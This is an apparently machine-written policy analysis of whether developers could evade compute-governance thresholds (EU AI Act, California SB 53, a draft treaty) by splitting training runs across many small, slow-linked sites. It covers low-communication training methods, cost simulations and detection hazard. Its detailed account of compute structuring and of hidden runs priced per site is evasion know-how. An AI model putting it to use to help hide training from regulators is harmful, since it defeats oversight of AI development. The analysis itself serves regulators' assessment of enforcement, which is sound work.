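# The trade-off between stealth and training efficiency for a developer evading compute oversight

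## What compute rules cover and what avoiding them involves

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware that developers need to build it. "Compute" means computing work, or the capacity to do it. To train a large AI model, a developer uses specialised chips to repeatedly adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, based on an enormous body of data. The most capable models have come from very large training runs, and several governments have written rules that apply once a run, or the set of chips used for it, exceeds a stated size.

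A developer can try to escape such a rule by hiding the run. Frontier training (training the most capable models of the day) normally takes place in huge buildings that use a lot of power and are hard to hide. Smaller or scattered sites are easier to hide but worse for training. Whether compute rules can work against a determined developer depends on how much money, time and model quality the developer gives up with each step towards secrecy, and how well that step hides the run.

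### Why regulators count computing work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses compute as a proxy for dangerous abilities. Measuring the abilities themselves would be better, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

Compute has practical advantages as a proxy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that frontier developers cannot do without it, since the compute used in frontier training doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Chips are physical objects that an authority can count and withhold, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. There are also few manufacturers to watch, since a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

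*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the electricity demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030.

Developers put their training hardware in one place because the chips have to stay synchronized. Each group of chips processes a batch of data, computes a small correction to the model and shares it with all the other groups, several times a second. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, explains in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that every connection between chips adds a fixed delay, and that over long distances the speed of light in glass fibre also starts to matter. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) adds that one crew can maintain all the hardware when it is in one place,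 and that chips that share memory cope better when some of them fail.

### The lines that the rules draw

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second and commonly expressed in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A cluster is a set of chips linked closely enough to work on one job. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute, or the size of a cluster, above which a rule applies.

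Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s, running at a realistic but optimistic rate in a faster 8-bit format, would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP would take two centuries. A developer who wanted to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days would need some 12,000 such chips, which is why training runs of that size have taken place in large facilities.

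The United States was first to set a compute threshold, in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which lapsed as policy in January 2025. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is ten times lower. It came into force on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The amendments of July 2026 left it unchanged, as the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows, though the European Commission may still change it. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), uses the same threshold as the US order. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar transparency laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is far stricter than any of these, and they concede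 that the political will for it does not exist.

| Rule | Line for a training run | Line for a cluster | Above the line | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for mainly biological sequence data) | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center | Report to the government | No; October 2023 to January 2025 only |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, with extra duties | Yes, since August 2025 |
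| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | None | Disclosure and incident reports | Yes, since January 2026 |
| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP for monitoring, 10²⁴ for a ban | 16 H100-equivalents | Approval, ban or registration | No; a proposal |

The leading developers are now well past all of these thresholds. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He was objecting to a proposed federal cutoff a hundred times lower, which he said would burden smaller firms. A hidden run can therefore break a rule and still fall far short of the best models on the market. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, which is part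 of their case for restricting research as well as training. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take little more than 10²⁴ in two years.

The distinction between runs and clusters in the table matters more than the exact numbers. Outsiders must trust or audit the developer's own records to know a run's total compute, while a cluster occupies a building and draws power. Article 51 and SB 53 set thresholds for runs only. The Biden order also set one for clusters, but it was very high, at about 100,000 H100-equivalents if one counts 16-bit operations. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, noted that the order left the number format unclear. The draft treaty's cluster threshold is some 6,000 times lower. Scher and colleagues chose it so that a developer who stayed under it at a single site would need two years to complete a training run of the banned size.

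Splitting the work is the obvious response to a threshold for clusters. Kryś and colleagues use the term compute structuring for dividing a run into smaller workloads, for instance across several cloud providers, so that none of them attracts attention. (The term comes from banking, where structuring means breaking up a large cash deposit to stay under a reporting limit.) Structuring does not change the legal size of the run. Under SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the developer must count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training, and the threshold of 10²⁶ operations applies wherever the chips are. Splitting a run makes it harder to detect, but the developer still has the same legal duty and must conceal it to evade oversight.

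### How training can leave the large building

Until a few years ago, splitting up a big training run to avoid oversight would have been hopeless because the chips had to exchange data constantly. The methods that changed this build on a common technique called data parallelism. The developer makes several copies of the model, gives each a different share of the data, and has each compute its own correction to the weights. The copies then average their corrections so that they all start the next step with the same weights.

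In low-communication training, each copy instead trains alone for *H* steps before the averaging, which cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of *H*. The best-known version is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Later refinements send the model's parameters in portions while the chips keep computing, and compress what they send. Kryś and colleagues put the reduction in synchronisation at up to 500-fold. Rahman estimates that connections below 100 megabits a second could in theory be enough, whereas modern data centers have links of 400 gigabits a second or more.

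Copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and their average can be worse than any one of them. Each site must also be able to hold the model it is training, which gives a developer using small sites a reason to choose a small model. Published experiments have measured some of these effects, but on runs far smaller than those at the frontier.

Researchers disagree about how much this weakens compute rules. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that the fears were overstated. They said that only about a dozen companies owned enough data center capacity for a frontier run, however it was distributed, and that connecting many small sites would require conspicuous fibre construction. The second argument doesn't apply to Rahman's model, which assumes ordinary internet connections. The ownership argument is stronger. Kryś and colleagues,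 who take the threat of structuring seriously, also stress that low-communication training does not reduce the compute a developer needs. Someone still has to buy the chips, and a distributed run requires more of them.

### The evader's bill

Hiding a training run has five drawbacks for the developer: lower efficiency, more expensive hardware, extra sites and staff, delay, and the expected loss from being caught.

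Lost efficiency is the most technical of them, and Rahman's way of counting it is worth having. Take all the operations that the scattered chips perform, *C*. Multiply by a factor η, between 0 and 1, for what the splitting wastes. The result is local-equivalent compute, the amount that one well-connected cluster would have needed to do the same job:

*C*(local) = *C* × η

If the small sites forced the developer to train a model of the wrong size for its budget, a further factor χ corrects for that and gives quality-adjusted compute:

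*C*(quality) = *C*(local) × χ

If both factors are one half, for example, a scattered run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations yields a model that a normal developer could have trained with 10²⁵. Because legal thresholds count operations, a developer can cross one without getting the kind of model it was meant to cover.

A buyer who must avoid controlled or recorded channels also pays more for chips, or for time on someone else's. This premium multiplies the cost of wasted compute. If half the compute is wasted and each chip costs 50% more than usual, the hardware bill triples.

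Extra sites need their own power, cooling, network connections and repair staff. Rahman notes that Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, while training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 chips. In one hall, a shift of technicians can handle that routinely. The same chips spread across a thousand sites would fail about as often, but each repair would require a trip by someone who knows something about the project. Staff must be paid, and any of them could report the project.

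Delay is harder to price because it depends on what everyone else is doing. Rahman borrows a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting:

*T* = 1 / (*g*<sub>H</sub> + *g*<sub>S</sub> + *g*<sub>I</sub>)

The limit on a training run's useful length depends on the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. When all three are high, a rival who starts later with better tools will overtake a slow run. At recent growth rates, the limit is about four and a half months. For a treaty that slowed the whole field, Rahman assumes much lower rates and gets 740 days. Those rates are guesses, made in correspondence with the treaty's drafters, but the conclusion that slower growth raises the limit is convincing. A slow, hidden run is therefore a much better strategy when rules have stopped competitors' runs than in an open race, where it is a poor one.

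The last item is the chance of discovery multiplied by the resulting losses, which would be a fine or worse and usually the hardware and the model too. The chance of discovery grows with time. Detection hazard is the chance per unit of time that someone discovers a project that has stayed hidden so far. A steady hazard of 2% a month, for example, gives about an 11% chance of discovery over six months and 38% over two years. An evader can shorten the exposure only by running more chips at once, which requires more purchases and more or larger sites, and these raise the hazard. Rahman expects that evaders seeking the most capable models would often accept the longer run.

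### Three kinds of evader

People debating whether developers would accept less efficient training to evade oversight often confuse a firm avoiding paperwork, a firm avoiding a ban and a state cheating on a treaty. These evaders have different reasons for hiding, and different people are looking for them.

A firm under a reporting regime such as SB 53 may train whatever it likes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own risk practices while public bodies check the claims. A firm that hides a large training run avoids the work of disclosure and any embarrassment or liability that might follow. But it presumably also wants to sell the model, and releasing a strong model without having declared a large run would invite suspicion. Scattering its chips seems an odd way to cheat, because the authority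 relies on the firm's own count of its computing operations. California's lawmakers seem to have recognized this weakness, since the state's Department of Technology must consider each year whether outsiders can verify who falls under the law's definitions.

Under a prohibition, reporting the run is no longer an option, so the firm must hide it or go without the model. By hiding it, the firm stands to gain the model's entire value, less whatever it loses by not being able to sell openly. Rahman's study considers this kind of evader, a well-resourced developer that reports neither its model nor its hardware and can take up to two years while the authorities actively search. The authorities have the ordinary powers of a government over a company on its territory. Scher and colleagues mention sales records, financial information from chip distributors and interviews with the technicians who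 build data centers.

A state that cheats on a treaty holds all of those powers itself. It can keep its own police away from a site, classify the project and pay for it out of a defence budget. If it can build one large facility and keep foreigners out, it may not need to scatter its hardware. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but they treat covert state projects as one of the main ways their treaty could fail, and they acknowledge that registering chips may not be enough where a government undermines its own register. Other countries then have to do the searching, using satellites, intelligence services, defectors and inspections on demand. The penalties are also much more severe, ranging from sanctions to action to disrupt the project. Rahman's prices for scattered hardware are therefore quite useful to a regulator assessing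 a firm under a ban, but they are a weak guide to what a government would do, because it can control where its own inspectors go.

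## Training experiments across separate sites: the measured loss of efficiency

A developer who has to spread its chips across sites depends on low-communication training. Google and several start-ups have publicly trained models this way since 2023, so the loss of efficiency is partly known. Chips stand idle while data crosses a slow link, and their work improves the model less than it would in a single cluster. Engineers have removed most of the idle time. Training across a handful of sites makes the chips' work only slightly less effective, but the effect across hundreds of sites is largely unmeasured.

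### How the copies train and merge

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, set out the method that most later work builds on. One cycle goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same model, θ, and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for *H* steps. At each step, it reads a batch of text and nudges the parameters so that the copy would predict that text a little better.
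3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from those it started with. For site *m*, the difference is Δ<sub>m</sub> = θ − θ<sub>m</sub>.
4. The *M* sites average their differences: Δ = (Δ<sub>1</sub> + … + Δ<sub>M</sub>) / *M*.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer uses this average to update the old shared model, and every site receives the result. The outer optimizer has momentum, meaning that it carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds, which works much better than plain averaging.

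With eight copies of the model, the 2023 method performed as well as fully synchronized training on a standard collection of web text while communicating 500 times less. The models were small, though, and other groups' first replications reached only about a billion parameters.

The copies drift apart because each trains only on its own data between merges. The longer a copy trains alone, the more its updates are suited to its own parameters rather than to those of the other copies. Rahman compares two copies to walkers in parallel valleys with a hill between them. The average of their positions may be on the hill.

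Adding copies causes a further problem. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, found that the differences from separate copies point in almost unrelated directions, nearly at right angles to one another. If each has length *R*, their sum has length *R*√*M*, and dividing by *M* leaves an average of length

*R* / √*M*

With four copies, the merged change is half as long as any single copy's, and with sixteen it is a quarter as long. A developer can scale it back to full length, as the Google team did, but scaling doesn't make the copies' changes any more similar. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model with sixteen copies, scaling raised the average score on image tasks from 28.2 to 33.6, compared with 37.6 for eight copies. On text tasks, eight and sixteen copies scored the same.

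Rahman estimates that longer gaps between merges multiply training efficiency by 1 − α log<sub>10</sub>(*H*), where *H* is the number of steps between merges and α is about 0.05 for a model of 250 billion parameters. At fifty steps, the developer keeps 91% of the compute's value, and a gap ten times longer lowers that by five percentage points. The number of copies matters far more in Rahman's simulations, where the corresponding factor ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15, though the low end is extrapolated.

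### Controlled comparisons at Google

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) made the most careful measurements, in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, both in the ordinary way and with DiLoCo, which merged the copies of the model every 30 steps. Models of the same size got the same amount of text, however many copies shared it. They searched for the best settings in each case, then used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. They compared the finished models by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

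| Model size (parameters) | Change in loss, 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

These small percentages can correspond to much larger differences in compute, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In the team's fit for ordinary training, loss is proportional to *N*<sup>−0.095</sup>, where *N* is the number of parameters. The team gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew with *N*², and loss was proportional to compute to the power of about −0.048. By that conversion, offsetting the 1.1% penalty for eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters would take about 25% more compute, so the efficiency factor η is about 0.8. Offsetting the 3.9% penalty on the smallest model would take more than twice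 the compute. For four copies at 10 billion parameters, it would take less than a tenth more.

Comparing split runs with ordinary training slightly understates the loss from splitting. Charles and colleagues also ran DiLoCo with a single copy, which saves no communication, and it beat ordinary training at every size because the occasional momentum step helps. A developer with one site could use the same method. Against that baseline, eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters carry a compute penalty of about 35%. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the penalty for going from one copy to eight at a factor of 1.5, and at a factor of six if the trend is naively extended to 10,000 sites.

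The penalty shrank steadily as models grew to 2.4 billion parameters. With four copies, it then levelled off, at about 0.3% for both 2.4 and 10 billion parameters. The team had not searched for the best settings at the larger size, so poor tuning could explain this. Still, the result makes it harder for a regulator to assume that a model of several hundred billion parameters could be trained across separate sites with almost no penalty.

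Longer gaps between merges also raised the loss, though less for larger models. The team tried gaps of up to 300 steps. The length of the gap matters because their version of DiLoCo still needs fast links. In a simulation of a 405-billion-parameter model that merges every 100 steps, keeping the chips working 95% of the time required a connection of about 34 gigabits a second, compared with about 324 for ordinary training.

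In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the time sites spend waiting for each other's data. They sent the model's layers a few at a time while training continued, and compressed each number sent to four bits. In their main test, two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens (word fragments) and reached the same loss as ordinary training. The sites exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. The team estimated that the run would take just under nine hours over a 1-gigabit-per-second link, compared with more than six weeks for ordinary training. With unlimited bandwidth, either would take just under seven hours.

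Those results came from two copies and models of at most 4 billion parameters, and the method is easy to get wrong. Another group, in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), rebuilt only the part that lets training continue during transfers and tried it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training broke down after about 900 steps, or about 500 with the original paper's settings. The group concluded that sending the model in portions, which they had left out, was crucial to stable training. Google had not released its code, so they had to ask the original team about details. A hidden project would have to solve more of these problems alone.

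Both versions of DiLoCo require every site to merge on the same schedule, so one broken site can stall the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo removes that requirement. Sites send portions of the model to a central program, which merges whatever arrives within a short window and lets late sites catch up. Models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters trained this way across eight groups of chips matched ordinarily trained models on benchmarks. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, the method did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop failed chips and add them back later. A slow repair is therefore less damaging for a developer with many small sites.

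*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, more than twenty times faster than conventional synchronization would have. The links ran at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which is slow for a data center but 20 to 50 times what Rahman assumes an evader would have at each site.

### Covenant-72B and other runs over the internet

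Start-ups have worked with slower links and less control over their hardware. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, across up to 14 sites with eight H100 chips each. The sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent more than eight minutes synchronizing, so the chips were computing about 82% of the time.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run with much less waiting. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Up to 20 participants contributed to each merge, 16.9 on average, and at least 70 took part at some point. Anyone with suitable hardware could join.

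Each participant trained alone for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds over connections of at most 500 megabits a second down and 110 up. The chips were therefore computing 94.5% of the time. To keep the exchange short, each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in an update, rounded to two bits each, which made the updates more than 146 times smaller. It saved what it had not sent and added it to later updates. This saved remainder probably matters a great deal, since the Decoupled DiLoCo Team saw loss rise by 32% with two-bit updates in its own system.

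The 94.5% figure measures how busy the chips were, not how much the model learned from each operation. Nobody trained the same model on the same data in a single cluster to measure that. The nearest comparison is with Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 to Llama 2's 65.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6 to its 84.3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. But Covenant-72B's MMLU score was 62.5 before a final phase on better data, which made up little more than 1% of the training text. A difference in data that small can outweigh any loss from the slow links, so the benchmarks can't show how large that loss was. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, judged that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

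The team also had to adjust the run while it was under way. They lengthened the training schedule when fewer participants joined than planned, and reduced the size of the merged updates when progress stalled near the end.

In all these runs, each site had to hold a whole copy of the model. For Covenant-72B, that meant at least eight Nvidia B200 chips per participant, which is slightly more computing power than the 16 H100-equivalents at which the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would require registration. Pipeline parallelism removes the need for a whole copy at each site by giving each machine only a few of the model's layers. The machines have to pass intermediate results to one another constantly during every step, but each machine can be small. The method suits larger models better, because the computing in each layer grows faster than the data it passes on.

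Two runs in 2026 tested training across separate sites. *Agora* (Pluralis Research, 2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained over 40 days on 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, whose owners joined and left during the run. The system got 63% as much training out of its pooled compute as a centralized H100 baseline, and the model finished close to a centralized reference run. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports a model with more parameters than Covenant-72B, spread over 48 single-chip machines in five US data centers. The run trained at about 65% of the speed of machines in one place. Macrocosmos, the company behind it, stopped the run after two days to save money.

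| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Participants | Measured efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 14 at once | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Up to 20 per merge | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 330 over the run | 63% of a centralized baseline |
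| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 48 | 65% of co-located speed |

Orion-100B has the most parameters in the table and by far the least training. Covenant-72B used about 700 times as much compute and appears to be the largest completed run of this kind. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (April 2026) described a far bigger project on the same network, but it is a blockchain company's blog post about a plan, so it is weak evidence.

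### How far this is from the frontier

If leading models now take roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, they use about 2,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the gap was about 1,000-fold. It also found that the compute used in internet training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier runs, and calculated that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Those trends have not held so far. At those rates the gap should have narrowed to a few hundredfold by now, and Covenant-72B used no more compute than the top of the range Epoch AI gave for the biggest internet runs of 2025.

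Epoch AI doubts that bandwidth is the main constraint on these projects. It thinks developers could combine existing methods to train much larger models, but that gathering enough chips would be harder. The largest active network it found delivered about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, some 300 times less than a leading data center. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once had more computing power than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined. At its peak, it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days.

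The slow growth of these networks gives regulators only limited reassurance, because a rich evader would buy chips instead of waiting for volunteers. The degree of reassurance also depends on the rule. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute at which the EU's extra duties begin and about a two-hundredth of California's threshold. Under the draft treaty, it would already need monitoring, and a run using only about twice as much compute would be banned.

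### Open runs as a guide to hidden ones

None of these developers had any reason to hide. Covenant-72B's participants registered on a public blockchain and passed their updates through a commercial cloud storage service. About 24 took part at a time, more than the project needed for its roughly 17 useful contributions, so a newcomer could quickly replace anyone who dropped out. Google used its own facilities, network and engineers. A covert run would have to do without open recruitment and much of the outside help, and no published experiment has measured how much efficiency it would lose as a result.

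The other weakness is scale. The controlled comparisons stop at about 10 billion parameters and 16 copies, and no single experiment reached both limits. Rahman's simulator, which uses such results to estimate what hidden runs would cost, extrapolates them to models of 160 billion parameters or more and to hundreds or even thousands of sites. Rahman considers the extrapolations pessimistic, and new evidence supports this on one point: the simulator originally assumed that developers could shrink updates 16-fold, and Covenant-72B achieved 146-fold with little apparent harm. No similar check exists for the penalty for using many copies, which accounts for most of the simulated loss of efficiency. A regulator can therefore put reasonable trust in an estimate for ten sites, but an estimate for a thousand could be far too high or far too low.

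### Reinforcement learning needs less contact

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers now follow pretraining with a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Much of the work is producing attempts at problems, which is easy to spread across sites. Each site needs a recent copy of the model and some problems, and it sends back text. It makes no parameter changes that must be averaged with those of other sites, so the problem of copies drifting apart doesn't arise. The copy can be two to five updates out of date, which lets a site keep working while the next version arrives. The machines that adjust the parameters still need to exchange data with one another, but they can be a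 minority. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI describes as the largest run of its kind up to December 2025. The machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training.

Rahman therefore treats pretraining as the hard part for an evader and later training as comparatively easy. Later training still requires that each site can run the whole model, or share it with neighbours, and that somebody has already pretrained it. Prime Intellect started INTELLECT-2 from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The company had no need to scatter the work for INTELLECT-3, the larger successor, and trained it in a centralized setting.

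## Simulated costs of splitting a training run below the reporting size

Nobody has published an attempt to train a frontier-scale model across dozens of small sites with slow connections, so estimates of the cost come from simulation. The main study, by Rahman (May 2026), assumes that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is in force. It models a developer evading the treaty who keeps every site below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, links the sites over 100-megabit internet connections and has up to two years. For a given amount of training, the simulator searches for the cheapest hardware that could do it.

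Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, where the treaty's ban begins, would take $1.6 million of hardware. Reaching 10²⁵, the EU's threshold, would take $31 million, and reaching 10²⁶, California's, would take $3.8 billion. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls such costs "unappealing, but not prohibitive" for anyone with a reason to build frontier AI. (Rahman and the treaty's drafters work at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) "Not prohibitive" is fair for $31 million but a stretch for $3.8 billion, which few organizations could spend on chips.

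### How the simulator discounts the work

The first of Rahman's two discounts, η, turns raw operations into local-equivalent compute. It is itself a product of four numbers, each between 0 and 1:

η = η<sub>H</sub> × η<sub>comp</sub> × η<sub>rep</sub> × η<sub>act</sub>

- **η<sub>H</sub>** covers the loss from merging the copies of the model only now and then. It usually costs 2% to 10%.
- **η<sub>comp</sub>** covers the damage from compressing updates before sending them. After Covenant-72B's results, Rahman set it at 0.99.
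- **η<sub>rep</sub>** covers the loss from averaging many copies, and outweighs the others in most of the simulated runs.
- **η<sub>act</sub>** applies only when several sites share one copy of the model through pipeline parallelism. It covers the damage from compressing the intermediate results that they pass along.

The second discount, χ, gives quality-adjusted compute and comes from research on how to allocate training compute. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on less text or a small one on more. The balance that gives the best model is called Chinchilla-optimal, after a model DeepMind built in 2022 to demonstrate it, and is about 25 tokens per parameter in Rahman's results. Small sites lack the memory for a large model, so an evader with a lot of compute ends up training a small model on far more text than it can use well.

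### Why the last tenfold increase costs a hundredfold

The columns below are Rahman's three targets, measured in local-equivalent compute. The last three rows are calculated from the published results. The bottom row uses a hypothetical single cluster with the same prices, chip speed and two-year limit, but no losses from splitting.

| | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 2 | 34 | 4,706 |
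| Hardware cost | $1.6 million | $31 million | $3.8 billion |
| η | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| χ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Raw operations per unit of quality-adjusted compute | 1.3 | 4.3 | 12 |
| Raw operations per chip, relative to the lowest level | 100% | About 100% | About 7% |
| Hardware cost of a single cluster that could match the model | $1.3 million | $6.4 million | $21 million |

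Raising the target from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP increases the cost more than 120-fold because the chips are mostly idle at the higher target. η hardly changes. At the two lower targets, each site performs about 8 × 10²³ operations over the two years, or some 40% of what its chips could do at full speed. At the highest target, each site performs about 5 × 10²², less than 3% of full speed. The evader needs about nine times as many raw operations and gets a fifteenth as many from each chip, so the number of sites rises almost 140-fold.

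The chips are idle because the cheapest arrangement changes with scale. At first, the evader adds sites, each with its own copy of the model, and η falls as the copies multiply. With 625 sites and $441 million of hardware, the simulated run matches the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but η is down to 0.15, and more copies would add very little. Beyond that point, the simulator's cheapest solution is to split each copy across sites and merge the copies much more often. This brings η back up to about 0.4, but the sites now have to exchange data over ordinary internet lines during every training step, which leaves chips idle. The idle time does not lower η, which counts only operations that the chips perform, but the evader has to buy more hardware to make up for it.

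The 625-site run and the 4,706-site run perform almost the same number of raw operations, about 2.5 × 10²⁶. The 4,706-site run costs nearly nine times as much and achieves 1.75 times as much quality-adjusted compute.

Slow connections cause most of these costs. Rahman tested different connection speeds for a 10²⁵ FLOP run and found that the hardware would cost $2.8 billion at 10 megabits a second, $119 million at 30 megabits, and $13 million at a gigabit, compared with roughly $10 million for a single cluster. Latency makes little difference because sending an update takes far longer than the signal's travel time. A bandwidth cap would therefore greatly raise an evader's costs, but Rahman rejects the idea because it would have to hold consumer connections far below today's speeds, and there are too many broadband customers to audit.

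### Passing a threshold and matching a frontier model

The study's own quality figures do not support Rahman's conclusion that scattered training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". The $3.8 billion run produces a model only as good as one trained efficiently with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That equals Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It is less than a third of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 and about a fiftieth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP that leading models now take.

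Most of the shortfall comes from training too small a model. The top run trains a model of 180 billion parameters on about 1,300 tokens per parameter, 51 times the optimal ratio. With the same 10²⁶ FLOP of local-equivalent compute, a developer with one large cluster would train a model of about 800 billion parameters.

Rahman notes that developers overtrain on purpose because a smaller model is cheaper to run, so χ overstates the penalty for moderately overtrained models. This matters much more at 10²⁵ FLOP, where the ratio is seven times the optimum, than where it is 51 times. The simulator also minimizes the cost of reaching a given amount of local-equivalent compute, rather than finding the best model for the money, and an evader who cared about quality might arrange the hardware differently. Because training methods have improved, a developer who used GPT-4's compute today would get a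 better model than GPT-4. Such a model could still be dangerous, which is why the treaty's threshold is so low.

Because legal thresholds count raw operations, the three prices are also often higher than the cost of just breaking a rule. Rahman's 34-site run performs about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, well past the EU threshold, which a run of roughly 13 sites and $12 million would be enough to cross. Crossing California's threshold would take about 125 sites and $110 million. The $3.8 billion is the price of getting the full training value of 10²⁶ operations out of tiny, slow-linked sites.

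Neither law gives a developer a reason to use such sites. The EU and California set no threshold for clusters, so a firm hiding a run from them could use much larger sites, and Rahman finds that costs rise far less steeply when sites can be larger. The simulated costs for 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP are what it would cost to exceed the EU's or California's threshold if the draft treaty's limit on unregistered clusters also applied. They are more useful to regulators in Brussels or Sacramento for estimating what a cluster registry could add than for judging the strength of the current rules.

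### How long a hidden run can usefully last

Everything so far assumes that the evader has 740 days. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, derived the formula behind that limit. They considered a developer who has a fixed budget and a deadline *D*, and who must choose a starting date *S*. If hardware improves at a steady rate *g*, the computing speed that a dollar buys at time *S* is proportional to *e*<sup>*gS*</sup>, and the chips then run for *D* − *S*. The total is proportional to

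*e*<sup>*gS*</sup> × (*D* − *S*)

A developer who starts a training run later can use better chips but has less time to use them. If chips improve at rate *g*, a run from start date *S* to deadline *D* does the most computation when *g* × (*D* − *S*) = 1, so the best run lasts 1/*g*. Better software and growing budgets also favor a later start, so the full formula divides 1 by the sum of the growth rates for hardware, software and budgets.

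The rates are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. Rahman puts current yearly growth at 1.37-fold for the computing power a dollar buys, threefold for software and 3.5-fold for spending on training. The logarithms, 0.315, 1.099 and 1.253, add up to 2.67, which gives the limit of about four and a half months. For a world under the treaty, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6% in hardware, 50% in software and 3% in spending. The logarithms then add up to 0.493, which gives the 740 days.

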